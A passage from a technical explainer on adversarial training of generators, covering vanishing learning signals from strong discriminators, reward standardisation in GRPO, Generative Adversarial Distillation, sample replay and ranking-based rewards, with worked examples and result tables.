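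Such swings can arise because the generator and the discriminator keep reacting to each other. Suppose human stories average 500 words and generated ones 700. The discriminator gives shorter stories higher scores, so the generator shortens its stories. If it overshoots to 400 words before the discriminator adapts, shortness becomes a sign that a story was generated, and the reward starts to favor longer stories. Meanwhile, a dull story of the right length can score better than a good one of the wrong length, so the generator learns little about writing good stories.

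Damani and colleagues thought that the descriptions helped by removing superficial differences. Their comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing differences in length, because the descriptions also removed most of the original wording and formatting. Testing full stories of matched length would have helped separate these effects.

Hiding superficial cues also has a drawback, because the discriminator can't penalise a phrase that the generator repeats in every paragraph if the description leaves it out. But some cues are so easy to spot that leaving them in would make the comparison pointless. In a bug-fixing task, the generator wrote out its reasoning before the corrected code, while the human examples contained only code. Damani and colleagues removed the reasoning before passing the answer to the discriminator, since its presence alone would have identified every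 generated fix.

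## What happens to the learning signal when the discriminator is almost always right?

Once a discriminator finds one reliable cue, it soon scores almost every generated text near zero. A text generator learns from differences between the rewards of its own samples, so its learning signal fades when those rewards become nearly equal. An image generator instead receives the discriminator's gradient, which can fade as the score approaches zero.

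### Image generators

A discriminator first computes an unbounded number $s$, called the logit, and then squashes it into a probability, $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. In the original game, the generator tries to lower $\log(1-D)$. The slope of that quantity with respect to the logit is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log(1-D) = -D$$

By the chain rule, this factor multiplies the whole gradient the generator receives from a sample. The slope has size 0.5 for a fake that scores 0.5 but only 0.001 for one that scores 0.001, so the generator gets the weakest corrections from its least convincing fakes.

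Goodfellow and colleagues saw this problem in 2014 and suggested that the generator raise $\log D$ instead. The slope is then $1-D$, which is 0.999 for the fake that scores 0.001. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this helps because a classifier's gradient stays strong as long as its answer is wrong. In the original game, the generator maximises the discriminator's classification loss, so the generator's gradient disappears once the discriminator is right. In the alternative, the generator minimises a classification loss in which each fake is labelled "real", so its gradient fades only when the fakes fool the discriminator. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the experiments in the original GAN paper used this alternative, although the theory was about the first version.

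The alternative loss removes the squashing, but the generator can still learn only if the logit changes when the image changes. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proved that if the real and generated distributions don't overlap, there is a perfect discriminator that equals 1 on and around every real image and 0 on and around every generated one. A small change to a generated image then doesn't alter its score, so the gradient is exactly zero.

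Non-overlap is plausible for images. A generator typically turns a small set of random numbers into thousands of pixel values, so its outputs lie on a thin surface inside the space of all possible images. There is good evidence that real images also lie on such a surface. Two such surfaces may cross but almost never coincide over a whole stretch, just as two curves drawn at random on paper meet at points and not along segments. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, $\log 2$, however close together the surfaces are, so generated images can look excellent without lowering it.

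A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If its values and slopes are within $\epsilon$ of the perfect discriminator's, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. Improving the discriminator from $\epsilon = 0.1$ to $\epsilon = 0.001$ lowers this ceiling from about $0.11M$ to $0.001M$.

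Arjovsky and Bottou also measured the effect. They trained an image GAN called DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations. After 4,000 iterations, the generator's gradient under the original loss had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. Under the $\log D$ loss, the gradient generally grew but also became noisier, and updating the generator with it made the images worse.

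The noise arises because the gradient of $\log D$ is the gradient of $D$ divided by $D$. For a nearly perfect discriminator, both are close to zero on generated images, so the result is one small error divided by another. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if the errors are independent Gaussian noise, the updates are centred on zero with infinite variance, so they have no consistent direction. They acknowledged that full independence is too strong an assumption.

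They also showed that when the distributions overlap and the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of the alternative loss is that of the reverse KL divergence minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Reverse KL penalises the generator only slightly for missing parts of the data, which would favour narrow output, and the minus sign on the second term pushes the two distributions apart.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to text. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model can in principle write any real sentence, and the distributions of real and generated text always overlap a little. A policy gradient also never differentiates the discriminator, so what matters is whether different samples get different scores, not whether the score is flat around each sample.

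### Text generators

Suppose a generator can write only two texts, A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, and a single parameter $\theta$ controls the choice through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $pR_A + (1-p)R_B$. Since the derivative of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = p(1-p)(R_A - R_B)$$

The rewards affect the gradient only through their difference, so scores of 0.901 and 0.900 give the generator as weak a signal as scores of 0.002 and 0.001. The table shows the gradient when each text has probability 0.5.

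| Discriminator's scores for A and B | Reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | $D$ | 0.05 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | $D$ | 0.00025 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | $\log D$ | 0.17 |

With $D$ as the reward, the gradient in the second case is 200 times smaller than in the first, even though the discriminator still gives A twice B's score. Using $\log D$ as the reward restores the signal, because the difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the scores. The two pairs of scores are almost equally far apart in logits (0.81 and 0.69), but most of the second gap disappears when the discriminator converts the logits into probabilities.

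*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reported "severe gradient vanishing" in SeqGAN, which uses $D$ as its reward, when the discriminator was much stronger than the generator. The paper rescaled the rewards before using them.

The factor $p(1-p)$ can also make the gradient small. If A is excellent and scores 1, B scores 0, and the generator writes A once in a thousand attempts, the gradient is only about 0.001. The discriminator separates the two texts perfectly, but the generator almost never produces the one it should learn from. SeqGAN's generator was probably in this position when Yu and colleagues cut its pretraining short.

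### Vanishing and sparse rewards

Rewards can be sparse, vanishing, or both. A sparse reward comes rarely, for example only at the end of a sentence, while a vanishing reward hardly differs between samples, even if it comes after every token.

If two finished sentences score 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is sparse but informative. The generator learns which sentence was better, though not which words made it better. SeqGAN's rollouts give each token its own reward by averaging the discriminator's scores for sampled completions. This can't create differences that are missing from those scores. If every completion scores 0.001, every token's reward is also 0.001.

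Guo and colleagues objected that the discriminator's score arrives only when the text is complete, and that a single number carries little information about the structure of a long text. The second problem remains even when the reward varies a great deal between samples.

Sparse scoring can make the learning signal more likely to vanish. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, who trained a generator without likelihood training, argued that scoring only whole sentences would leave it with no signal at first, because every complete sentence would be an obvious fake. They instead rewarded each token with $2D-1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. This probably helped partly because short openings are harder to classify, so an early token can earn a useful reward even when the discriminator is sure to reject the full sentence.

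### The same problem without a GAN

Reward signals can also vanish when the reward is fixed. In the two-text example, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|R_A - R_B|$, so the gradient is never more than half of it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version for language models. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$ sampled from the model,

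$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\cdot \mathrm{STD}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's raw token scores respond to its parameters. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. A model whose answers are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose answers are all equally good.

Razin and colleagues looked for this condition in seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of them, many prompts had both a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. In one of the three, NarrativeQA, each prompt contains a passage and a question about it, and the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering. Its samples for such a prompt all earned about the same low reward, and reinforcement learning improved them little.

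Bad luck in sampling could also explain this result, since a model can't learn from a good answer it never samples. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments on classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on inputs with little reward variation. Supervised training, which shows the model the correct answer, quickly reached the maximum. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning but only as $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$ for supervised training, where STD is the standard deviation of the reward. At a standard deviation of 0.01, $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ is 10,000 and $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$ is about 4.6.

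Raising the learning rate lowered the average training reward on NarrativeQA. The default setting reached 0.10, while learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher reached between 0.01 and 0.05. Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. A higher learning rate enlarges the gradient from every prompt equally, so prompts with little variation still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, has the same limitation because it works on the whole batch.

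A language GAN without prompts, such as SeqGAN, is slightly better off because Adam can largely undo the shrinkage if all its rewards shrink together. But Adam can't remove noise from the rewards, and that noise matters more as the real differences between rewards get smaller.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to RLHF. A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. This depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate model can give all of a language model's likely answers almost the same score. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises tenfold.

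To test the theory, Razin and colleagues tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B with several rewards. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a stand-in for true human preferences. They also made a version of ArmoRM that ranked answers identically but gave them scores that were closer together, and trained their own reward models on ArmoRM's judgements. The table shows four of the rewards on a common scale.

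| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on answers from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
| "True" reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| "True" reward with less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward that ranked outputs perfectly but gave them similar scores raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation between a reward's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. That figure comes from only a handful of rewards, including one built to be accurate but have little variance, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how often it occurs.

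Higher variance wasn't enough either. Over longer training, gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall as the language model learned to exploit their errors. In another experiment, the publicly available reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in the score it assigned, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

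Reward variance also depends on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one model's answers but nearly equal rewards to another's. A language GAN's generator changes throughout training, so a discriminator that gave useful rewards earlier may later give nearly equal ones, unless retraining it restores the differences.

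### Standardised rewards

Many current systems rescale rewards automatically. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO originally used the group's average reward as the baseline to save memory, because earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the language model, to estimate it. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If a group contains one copy of A and one of B from the earlier example, their standardised rewards are +1 and −1, and the gradient is 0.5 in all three rows of the table.

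*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for language models, credits standardisation with keeping the gradient reliable even when rewards are sparse. That holds if the differences between rewards are real. If the discriminator scored A at 0.002 and B at 0.001 only because of the last batch it trained on, GRPO still takes a full-sized step, but in a random direction, whereas without standardisation the generator would barely have moved.

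Standardising also changes how much each prompt counts. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong have a low standard deviation, so they produce larger standardised rewards. With 16 answers, a correct one gets +1 if half are correct, but +3.9 if it is the only correct one.

When all the rewards in a group are identical, the numerator is zero for every answer, so the group contributes no gradient. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. Identical rewards are common when the reward is a simple check of the final answer. With groups of 16, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time produces only wrong answers in 85% of groups, and one that it solves 95% of the time produces only right answers in 44%.

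*DAPO* (2025) reports that such uniform groups became more common during training as the model mastered more problems, so each batch held fewer useful prompts. Its training system discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step, the last of several changes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding uniform groups concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, because the hardest prompts rarely produce a mixed group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still discards uniform groups but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems.

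Discarding groups with uniform scores would do little to help a language GAN. A neural discriminator almost never gives two texts exactly the same score, so nearly all groups would be kept, even when the differences in their scores are meaningless.

Generative Adversarial Distillation, the method described earlier that trains smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, uses a discriminator with an unbounded score. GRPO standardises that score, so neither a low score nor a small gap between scores should shrink the update. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SODA* that the method's reward saturates and the gradients vanish if the discriminator becomes too strong. That describes SeqGAN well, but the more likely danger in the newer method is that the score differences become noise. The discriminator's loss does saturate, because once it scores every GPT-5-Chat answer far above every student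 answer, it has little left to learn from comparing them.

### When accuracy does harm

A discriminator can be almost always right and still rank the generator's samples well. In the earlier example with strings of 1,600 bits, generated strings had too many 1s, and the best possible discriminator was right 98% of the time. Its logit is $\log(p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{gen}})$, which falls by 0.2 for each additional 1.

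| Ones in a generated string | Logit | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 860 | −4.0 | 0.018 |
| 880 | −8.0 | 0.0003 |
| 900 | −12.0 | 0.000006 |

All three strings are typical of the generator, and the discriminator confidently labels each one as generated while still ranking them in the right order. With $D$ as the reward, strings with 880 and 900 ones would receive almost the same reward, but their logits differ by 4. The discriminator's accuracy doesn't prevent the generator from learning to write fewer ones.

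A trained discriminator may not preserve this order. It is trained to tell real text from generated text, and it gains almost nothing from ranking one fake above another once both scores are tiny. Lowering a fake's score from 0.002 to 0.001 reduces the discriminator's loss on it by only 0.001. In the extreme case, a discriminator that has memorised its training captions gives every other caption a score of zero. A fluent new caption then scores no higher than a string of random words, and rescaling the scores can't recover the missing ranking.

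High accuracy is therefore harmful only when the discriminator's scores no longer rank the generator's own samples. If the ranking is intact, rescaling can fix small gaps between scores. Training two discriminators from different random starting points and comparing how they rank the same generated texts would test this directly. If the rankings disagree, the generator is mostly learning from noise. Agreement means the signal is real, though it may only reflect a shared preference for shorter texts.

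## Does it help to hold the discriminator back?

A discriminator that is almost always right may stop ranking the generator's samples usefully, so an obvious remedy is to weaken it. Developers can train it less often, give it a smaller network or keep it from overfitting. They can also choose how accurate it is when adversarial training begins. *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of this initial accuracy.

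### Starting accuracy and update schedules

Yang and colleagues trained a translation system in much the same way as SeqGAN. The discriminator received a Chinese sentence with an English translation and predicted whether a person had written the translation. Its score made up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% was BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. They pretrained five discriminators to accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and trained a generator with each. The generator trained with the 80% discriminator produced the best translations, and those trained with weaker or stronger discriminators did badly.

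Their explanation was that a strong discriminator penalises almost everything, so the generator never learns what a good translation looks like, while a weak one pushes it in arbitrary directions. The first effect may depend on their choice to subtract a fixed baseline of 0.5, rather than the average score, from the discriminator's score. If a strong discriminator gives every translation about 0.05, its part of the reward is 70% of −0.45, or about −0.32, for every sample. BLEU can add at most 0.30, so the total stays negative and the generator lowers the probability of whatever it wrote. These changes cancel out on average, but they add a lot of noise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it would avoid this problem.

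All five discriminators kept training alongside the generator, so they differed only in how they started. SeqGAN's experiments varied the pace of training instead. When the generator got many updates for each round of discriminator training, the rewards became misleading. Yu and colleagues found that training the discriminator for more epochs on each set of generated sequences made training steadier. Generating several new sets per round, and pairing each with the same real sequences, also improved the results. They concluded that the discriminator should not be held back but kept close to the best possible one for the current generator.

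Their sequences were only 20 tokens long, though, and the generator had already converged under likelihood training, so the discriminator probably had a smaller advantage than it would have on long texts.

### Dropout, weight decay and smaller networks

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and weight decay pulls its parameters towards zero. Both make it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. Yu and colleagues used dropout and a penalty similar to weight decay in SeqGAN's discriminator, but the largest test of such methods used simulated robots. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate demonstrations of walking, opening a door or hammering a nail. A discriminator learned to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the discriminator's score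 was the agent's reward.

The discriminator needed no such regularisation on the four easiest tasks. On harder tasks, regularisation helped, and dropout and weight decay worked about as well as a method designed specifically for adversarial training. Dropout worked best at high rates, removing half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. Without any regularisation inside the network, the discriminator did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. When the demonstrations came from people instead of another trained agent, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates worked better, and regularisation mattered more.

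The likely reason is that the discriminators had very little data. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and Orsini and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each. A large network could memorise this data, just as a text discriminator can memorise a small set of captions. Regularisation lowers accuracy on the training data, but the lost accuracy did not help the agent.

The same experiments don't support training the discriminator less in general. The discriminator did best with the largest possible store of the agent's past behaviour, and doubling its training batches helped slightly on the harder set of tasks. Memorisation is also probably less of a danger for a pretrained language model with 200,000 example answers than for a small network with 11 demonstrations.

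### Generative Adversarial Distillation

The best-documented recent test of balance between generator and discriminator is Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), in which Chi and colleagues trained smaller Qwen and Llama models (the students) to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher). The students learn only from the teacher's text because OpenAI doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it.

The training data consist of 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each with one answer from GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the network's state after the last token into a single score. Training then has two stages:

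1. **Joint warm-up, one epoch.** The student learns the teacher's answers by likelihood training. Meanwhile, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
2. **Adversarial training, two epochs.** The student writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The discriminator then trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's answer to that prompt.

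For a teacher's answer $y_T$ and a student's answer $y_S$, the discriminator's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the teacher's answer scores 3 points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so training never requires the discriminator to classify a single answer as real or fake.

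To evaluate the students, Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own answer to each prompt and rate both answers from 1 to 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined points, so 50 means its ratings were equal to GPT-4o's. The table gives results on 500 new prompts from the same source as the training data. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Likelihood training only | GAD |
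|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also came first on three other sets of prompts, where likelihood training sometimes made the student worse. Human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons, and preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time.

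Longer answers may explain some of the gain in GPT-4o's scores. On the main test, the GAD students' answers were 13% to 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's, while those of students trained by likelihood were within about 3% of its length. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, which probably favours longer answers. It's odd that training against the discriminator didn't prevent this, since length is an easy cue to detect. Chi and colleagues picked each model's best checkpoint by GPT-4o score, after excluding checkpoints whose answers were of unacceptable length.

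Their tests of balance changed one part of the method at a time. "Other prompts" is the average over the three other sets.

| Student | Version | Main test | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| | No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| | Likelihood training only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Standard GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
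| | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| | Cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| | Likelihood training only | 47.5 | 46.2 |

Skipping the discriminator's warm-up did the most damage. The 7B student ended up slightly worse than with likelihood training alone, and worse than when Chi and colleagues skipped the student's own warm-up (49.7). An untrained discriminator's scores are close to random, and GRPO standardises them, so the student probably made full-sized updates in meaningless directions. Similarly, Orsini and colleagues found that robots first trained by plain imitation got worse quickly once adversarial training began, because the networks guiding them still had random parameters.

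A larger discriminator didn't help either. With a 7B discriminator, the 3B student lost most of its advantage over likelihood training. The 7B student lost only 0.3 points with a 14B discriminator, which is too little to mean much on 500 prompts. Chi and colleagues took this as evidence that the two models should be evenly matched. They may be right, but they tested no discriminator smaller than its student, so the results can't show whether a weaker discriminator helps. The larger discriminators also didn't start as copies of the student, so size wasn't the only difference.

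Cross-entropy, the original GAN loss, trains the discriminator to classify each answer separately as real or generated. Using it lowered the 3B student's score by 1.0 point on the main test and 1.5 on the others. A pairwise comparison holds the prompt fixed, so differences in answer quality between prompts can't bias the discriminator.

### Replaying older samples

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers can lose its ability to recognise older mistakes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) changed GAD so that half of each discriminator batch came from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. Each comparison contained a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's answer and an earlier answer from the student. The old comparisons replaced new ones, so the discriminator did no extra training. The student still learned only from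 its latest answers.

Ma and colleagues first worked out what the pairwise loss teaches. For a given prompt, let $\tau(y)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$, and let $q(y)$ be its probability among the student answers in the discriminator's training data. If the discriminator scores answer $a$ higher than answer $b$ by $d$, this pair of answers contributes

$$\tau(a)\,q(b)\log(1+e^{-d}) + \tau(b)\,q(a)\log(1+e^{d})$$

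to the average loss. The first term covers cases where the teacher wrote $a$ and the student wrote $b$, and the second covers the reverse. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d = \log\frac{\tau(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{\tau(b)}{q(b)}$, so the best possible score is

$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Apart from this constant, it is the logit of the optimal discriminator in an ordinary GAN. Replay changes $q$, so it changes the reward that the discriminator is trying to learn.

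In Ma and colleagues' example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. A discriminator trained only on fresh answers scores A above B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If the student's earlier answers were evenly split and make up half of the student answers in the training data, the gap falls to 2.01. The reward therefore reacts less to a temporary change in the student. But GRPO standardises rewards, so with only two possible answers the smaller gap makes no difference to the update. They point out that replaying earlier answers affects the student only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores.

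Replay can change the order when there are three kinds of answer. Suppose a student used to invent facts and has recently started refusing to answer instead.

| Answer | Teacher | Student now | Student earlier | Best score, fresh answers only | Best score, half replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented facts | 5% | 1% | 49% | 1.61 | −1.61 |
| Refusal | 5% | 49% | 1% | −2.28 | −1.61 |

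When the discriminator trains only on fresh answers, it gives invented facts the highest score, because the student now produces them less often than the teacher does. A large update could bring the old mistake back, and the discriminator would have to learn to penalise it again. With replay, the discriminator gives the correct answer the highest score.

Replay also introduces a bias. If the student matched the teacher exactly, every answer should get the same score, but the pool would still lower the scores of answers the student used to overproduce. Ma and colleagues proved that replay makes the reward more accurate if it removes more error from noise than it adds through bias, but they assumed this condition and did not measure it. Their pool covered only the last 16 training steps, which probably kept the bias small.

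They tested the method on two students, with three language models as judges. The scores below are averaged over four prompt sets, and a score of 50 again means parity with a reference answer.

| Student | Judge | Likelihood training only | GAD | GAD with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
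| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Replay raised GAD's average by 1.0 to 2.0 points, and it scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. Those combinations aren't independent, because the judges rated the same answers. Each comparison also uses only three training runs per method.

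The table is less favorable to plain GAD. For the Qwen student, two of the three judges put it only 0.1 and 0.5 points above likelihood training, whereas Chi and colleagues had found a gain of 1.6 on their main test. The two evaluations used different judges and generated the students' answers differently. Choosing the best checkpoint by GPT-4o score may also have inflated the original result.

### Dominance and defeat in one run

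Ma and colleagues also recorded how often the discriminator scored GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's latest one, just before each of 748 updates. In plain GAD, the discriminator dominated for most of the run, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. But its accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41.4%, meaning that it scored the student's answer higher more often than not.

These dips, which an average would hide, matter because the reward is least trustworthy when they happen. The student has moved to answers that the discriminator hasn't learned to recognise, and GRPO makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. With replay, accuracy dipped below 50% only once, to 46.1%, and average accuracy rose slightly, to 90.3%. So the better students in this study trained against a discriminator that was, if anything, a little stronger. These figures come from one run of each method, and they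 also depend on the two students, which developed differently.

Ma and colleagues also had the final discriminators from the two methods score the same answers, eight for each of 128 prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This suggests that the discriminators picked up a real signal, although both had started from the same warm-up, and the answers came from the student as it was before adversarial training.

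Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, also used replay to keep the critic from forgetting. A single language model both answers questions and acts as the critic, which reasons about which of two answers came from an expert and may declare a tie. The critic's training batches mix new answers with samples from all past ones. An earlier version, in which the critic judged one answer at a time, was unstable. They explained that such a critic can only guess once the generator matches the expert, so its rewards become noise. They found the option of a tie crucial for good results.

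### Training the discriminator more

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went further in the same direction. They used worked solutions to train models to reason, and after 250 warm-up steps they updated the discriminator three times for every generator update. They argued that a single update leaves the discriminator too far behind, which makes its reward noisy and easy to exploit. They also trained the discriminator on samples from the 50 most recent batches and capped extreme rewards.

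The cap made little difference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 3B Llama model scored between 52% and 58% at every setting, including 58% with no cap. The ablations didn't vary the update ratio or the size of the store, so it's unclear how much either contributed.

Changing the discriminator's task had a much larger effect. If every expert solution counts as good and every generated one as bad, the discriminator can succeed by learning the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues instead counted a generated solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's. This raised a 3B Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 31% to 56%. They also added expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples. Accuracy barely changed, but the reward depended less on formatting and more on whether the solution was correct.

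This approach makes the discriminator worse at telling expert text from generated text but better at judging the reasoning. It needs problems whose answers can be compared. On school maths, matching the expert's answer is almost the same as marking the solution, so much of the improvement may come from that check rather than the adversarial training.

### When a weaker discriminator is easier to exploit

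Weakening a discriminator helps when it removes accuracy that the generator couldn't learn from, such as accuracy gained by memorising examples. It achieves little if it only makes the scores less extreme. In the example with strings of 1,600 bits, halving every logit would raise a typical fake's score from 0.0003 to 0.018 without changing the ranking. A developer can get the same effect by rescaling the reward, and GRPO does so automatically.

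A weaker discriminator becomes a problem when it can no longer detect real flaws. Suppose its network is so small that it learns to use only the first 100 of the 1,600 bits. Its accuracy is then at most 69%, which looks like a healthy balance, and its rewards vary clearly between samples. But the generator can get the highest possible reward by correcting those 100 bits and leaving the other 1,500 unchanged.

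Infrequent updates are also risky because they give the generator time to exploit the discriminator's mistakes. When Chi and colleagues completely froze the discriminator, their student was writing far too much text after about 300 steps. The evidence therefore favours a discriminator that is roughly the generator's size, has its own warm-up, trains at least as often as the generator and still sees some older samples. Stronger regularisation makes sense when there are few real examples.

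The discriminator's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the balance is right. A fall towards 50% may mean that the generator has become good or that it has learned to fool the discriminator without improving. Fanconi and colleagues saw the latter when they trained a 7B Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The learned reward rose and the discriminator's accuracy fell, but the model's score on new questions showed no lasting improvement. This happened more often when the discriminator rewarded every token. On GSM8K, the same model solved 38% of problems after training with a reward for every token and 86% with one reward per solution, compared with 70% after likelihood training. Fanconi and colleagues could detect the failure because the questions had known answers. For open-ended writing, developers have to rely on human raters or on judges such as GPT-4o,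 which may favour longer answers.

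## Can the reward be reshaped so that it does not go flat?

Developers can also keep the discriminator as it is and change how they convert its output into a reward. Researchers tried several ways to do this with small recurrent networks between 2017 and 2020, and some of their ideas have reappeared in methods for large pretrained models.

### Rankings in place of verdicts

Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, replaced the discriminator's yes-or-no verdict with a competition between sentences. Their system, RankGAN, turns every sentence into a vector of features and compares it with a reference sentence $u$ written by a person. The cosine similarity $\alpha(s,u)$ between the two vectors runs from −1 to 1. In competition with a set $C$ of other sentences, sentence $s$ scores

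$$P(s \mid u, C) = \frac{\exp(\gamma\,\alpha(s,u))}{\sum_{s' \in C \cup \{s\}} \exp(\gamma\,\alpha(s',u))}$$

and RankGAN averages this share over several references. The ranker learns to give human sentences a large share. The generator's reward is the share its own sentence wins against human ones.

Lin and colleagues argued that such scores would relieve vanishing gradients. With a single competitor and $\gamma = 1$, the reward can't fall below 0.12. But rewards can still be nearly identical. If the ranker gives every generated sentence a similarity near −1, they all score about 0.12 and the generator learns nothing.

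On SeqGAN's synthetic test, RankGAN had a plausibility score of 8.25, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN (lower is better). Human judges gave RankGAN's Chinese poems an average of 4.52, compared with 3.58 for SeqGAN's and 6.69 for poems by people.

In LeakGAN, Guo and colleagues used actual ranks. They sorted the rewards in a batch of $B$ samples from highest to lowest and replaced each one with

$$R_i = \sigma\!\left(12\left(0.5 - \frac{\text{rank}(i)}{B}\right)\right)$$

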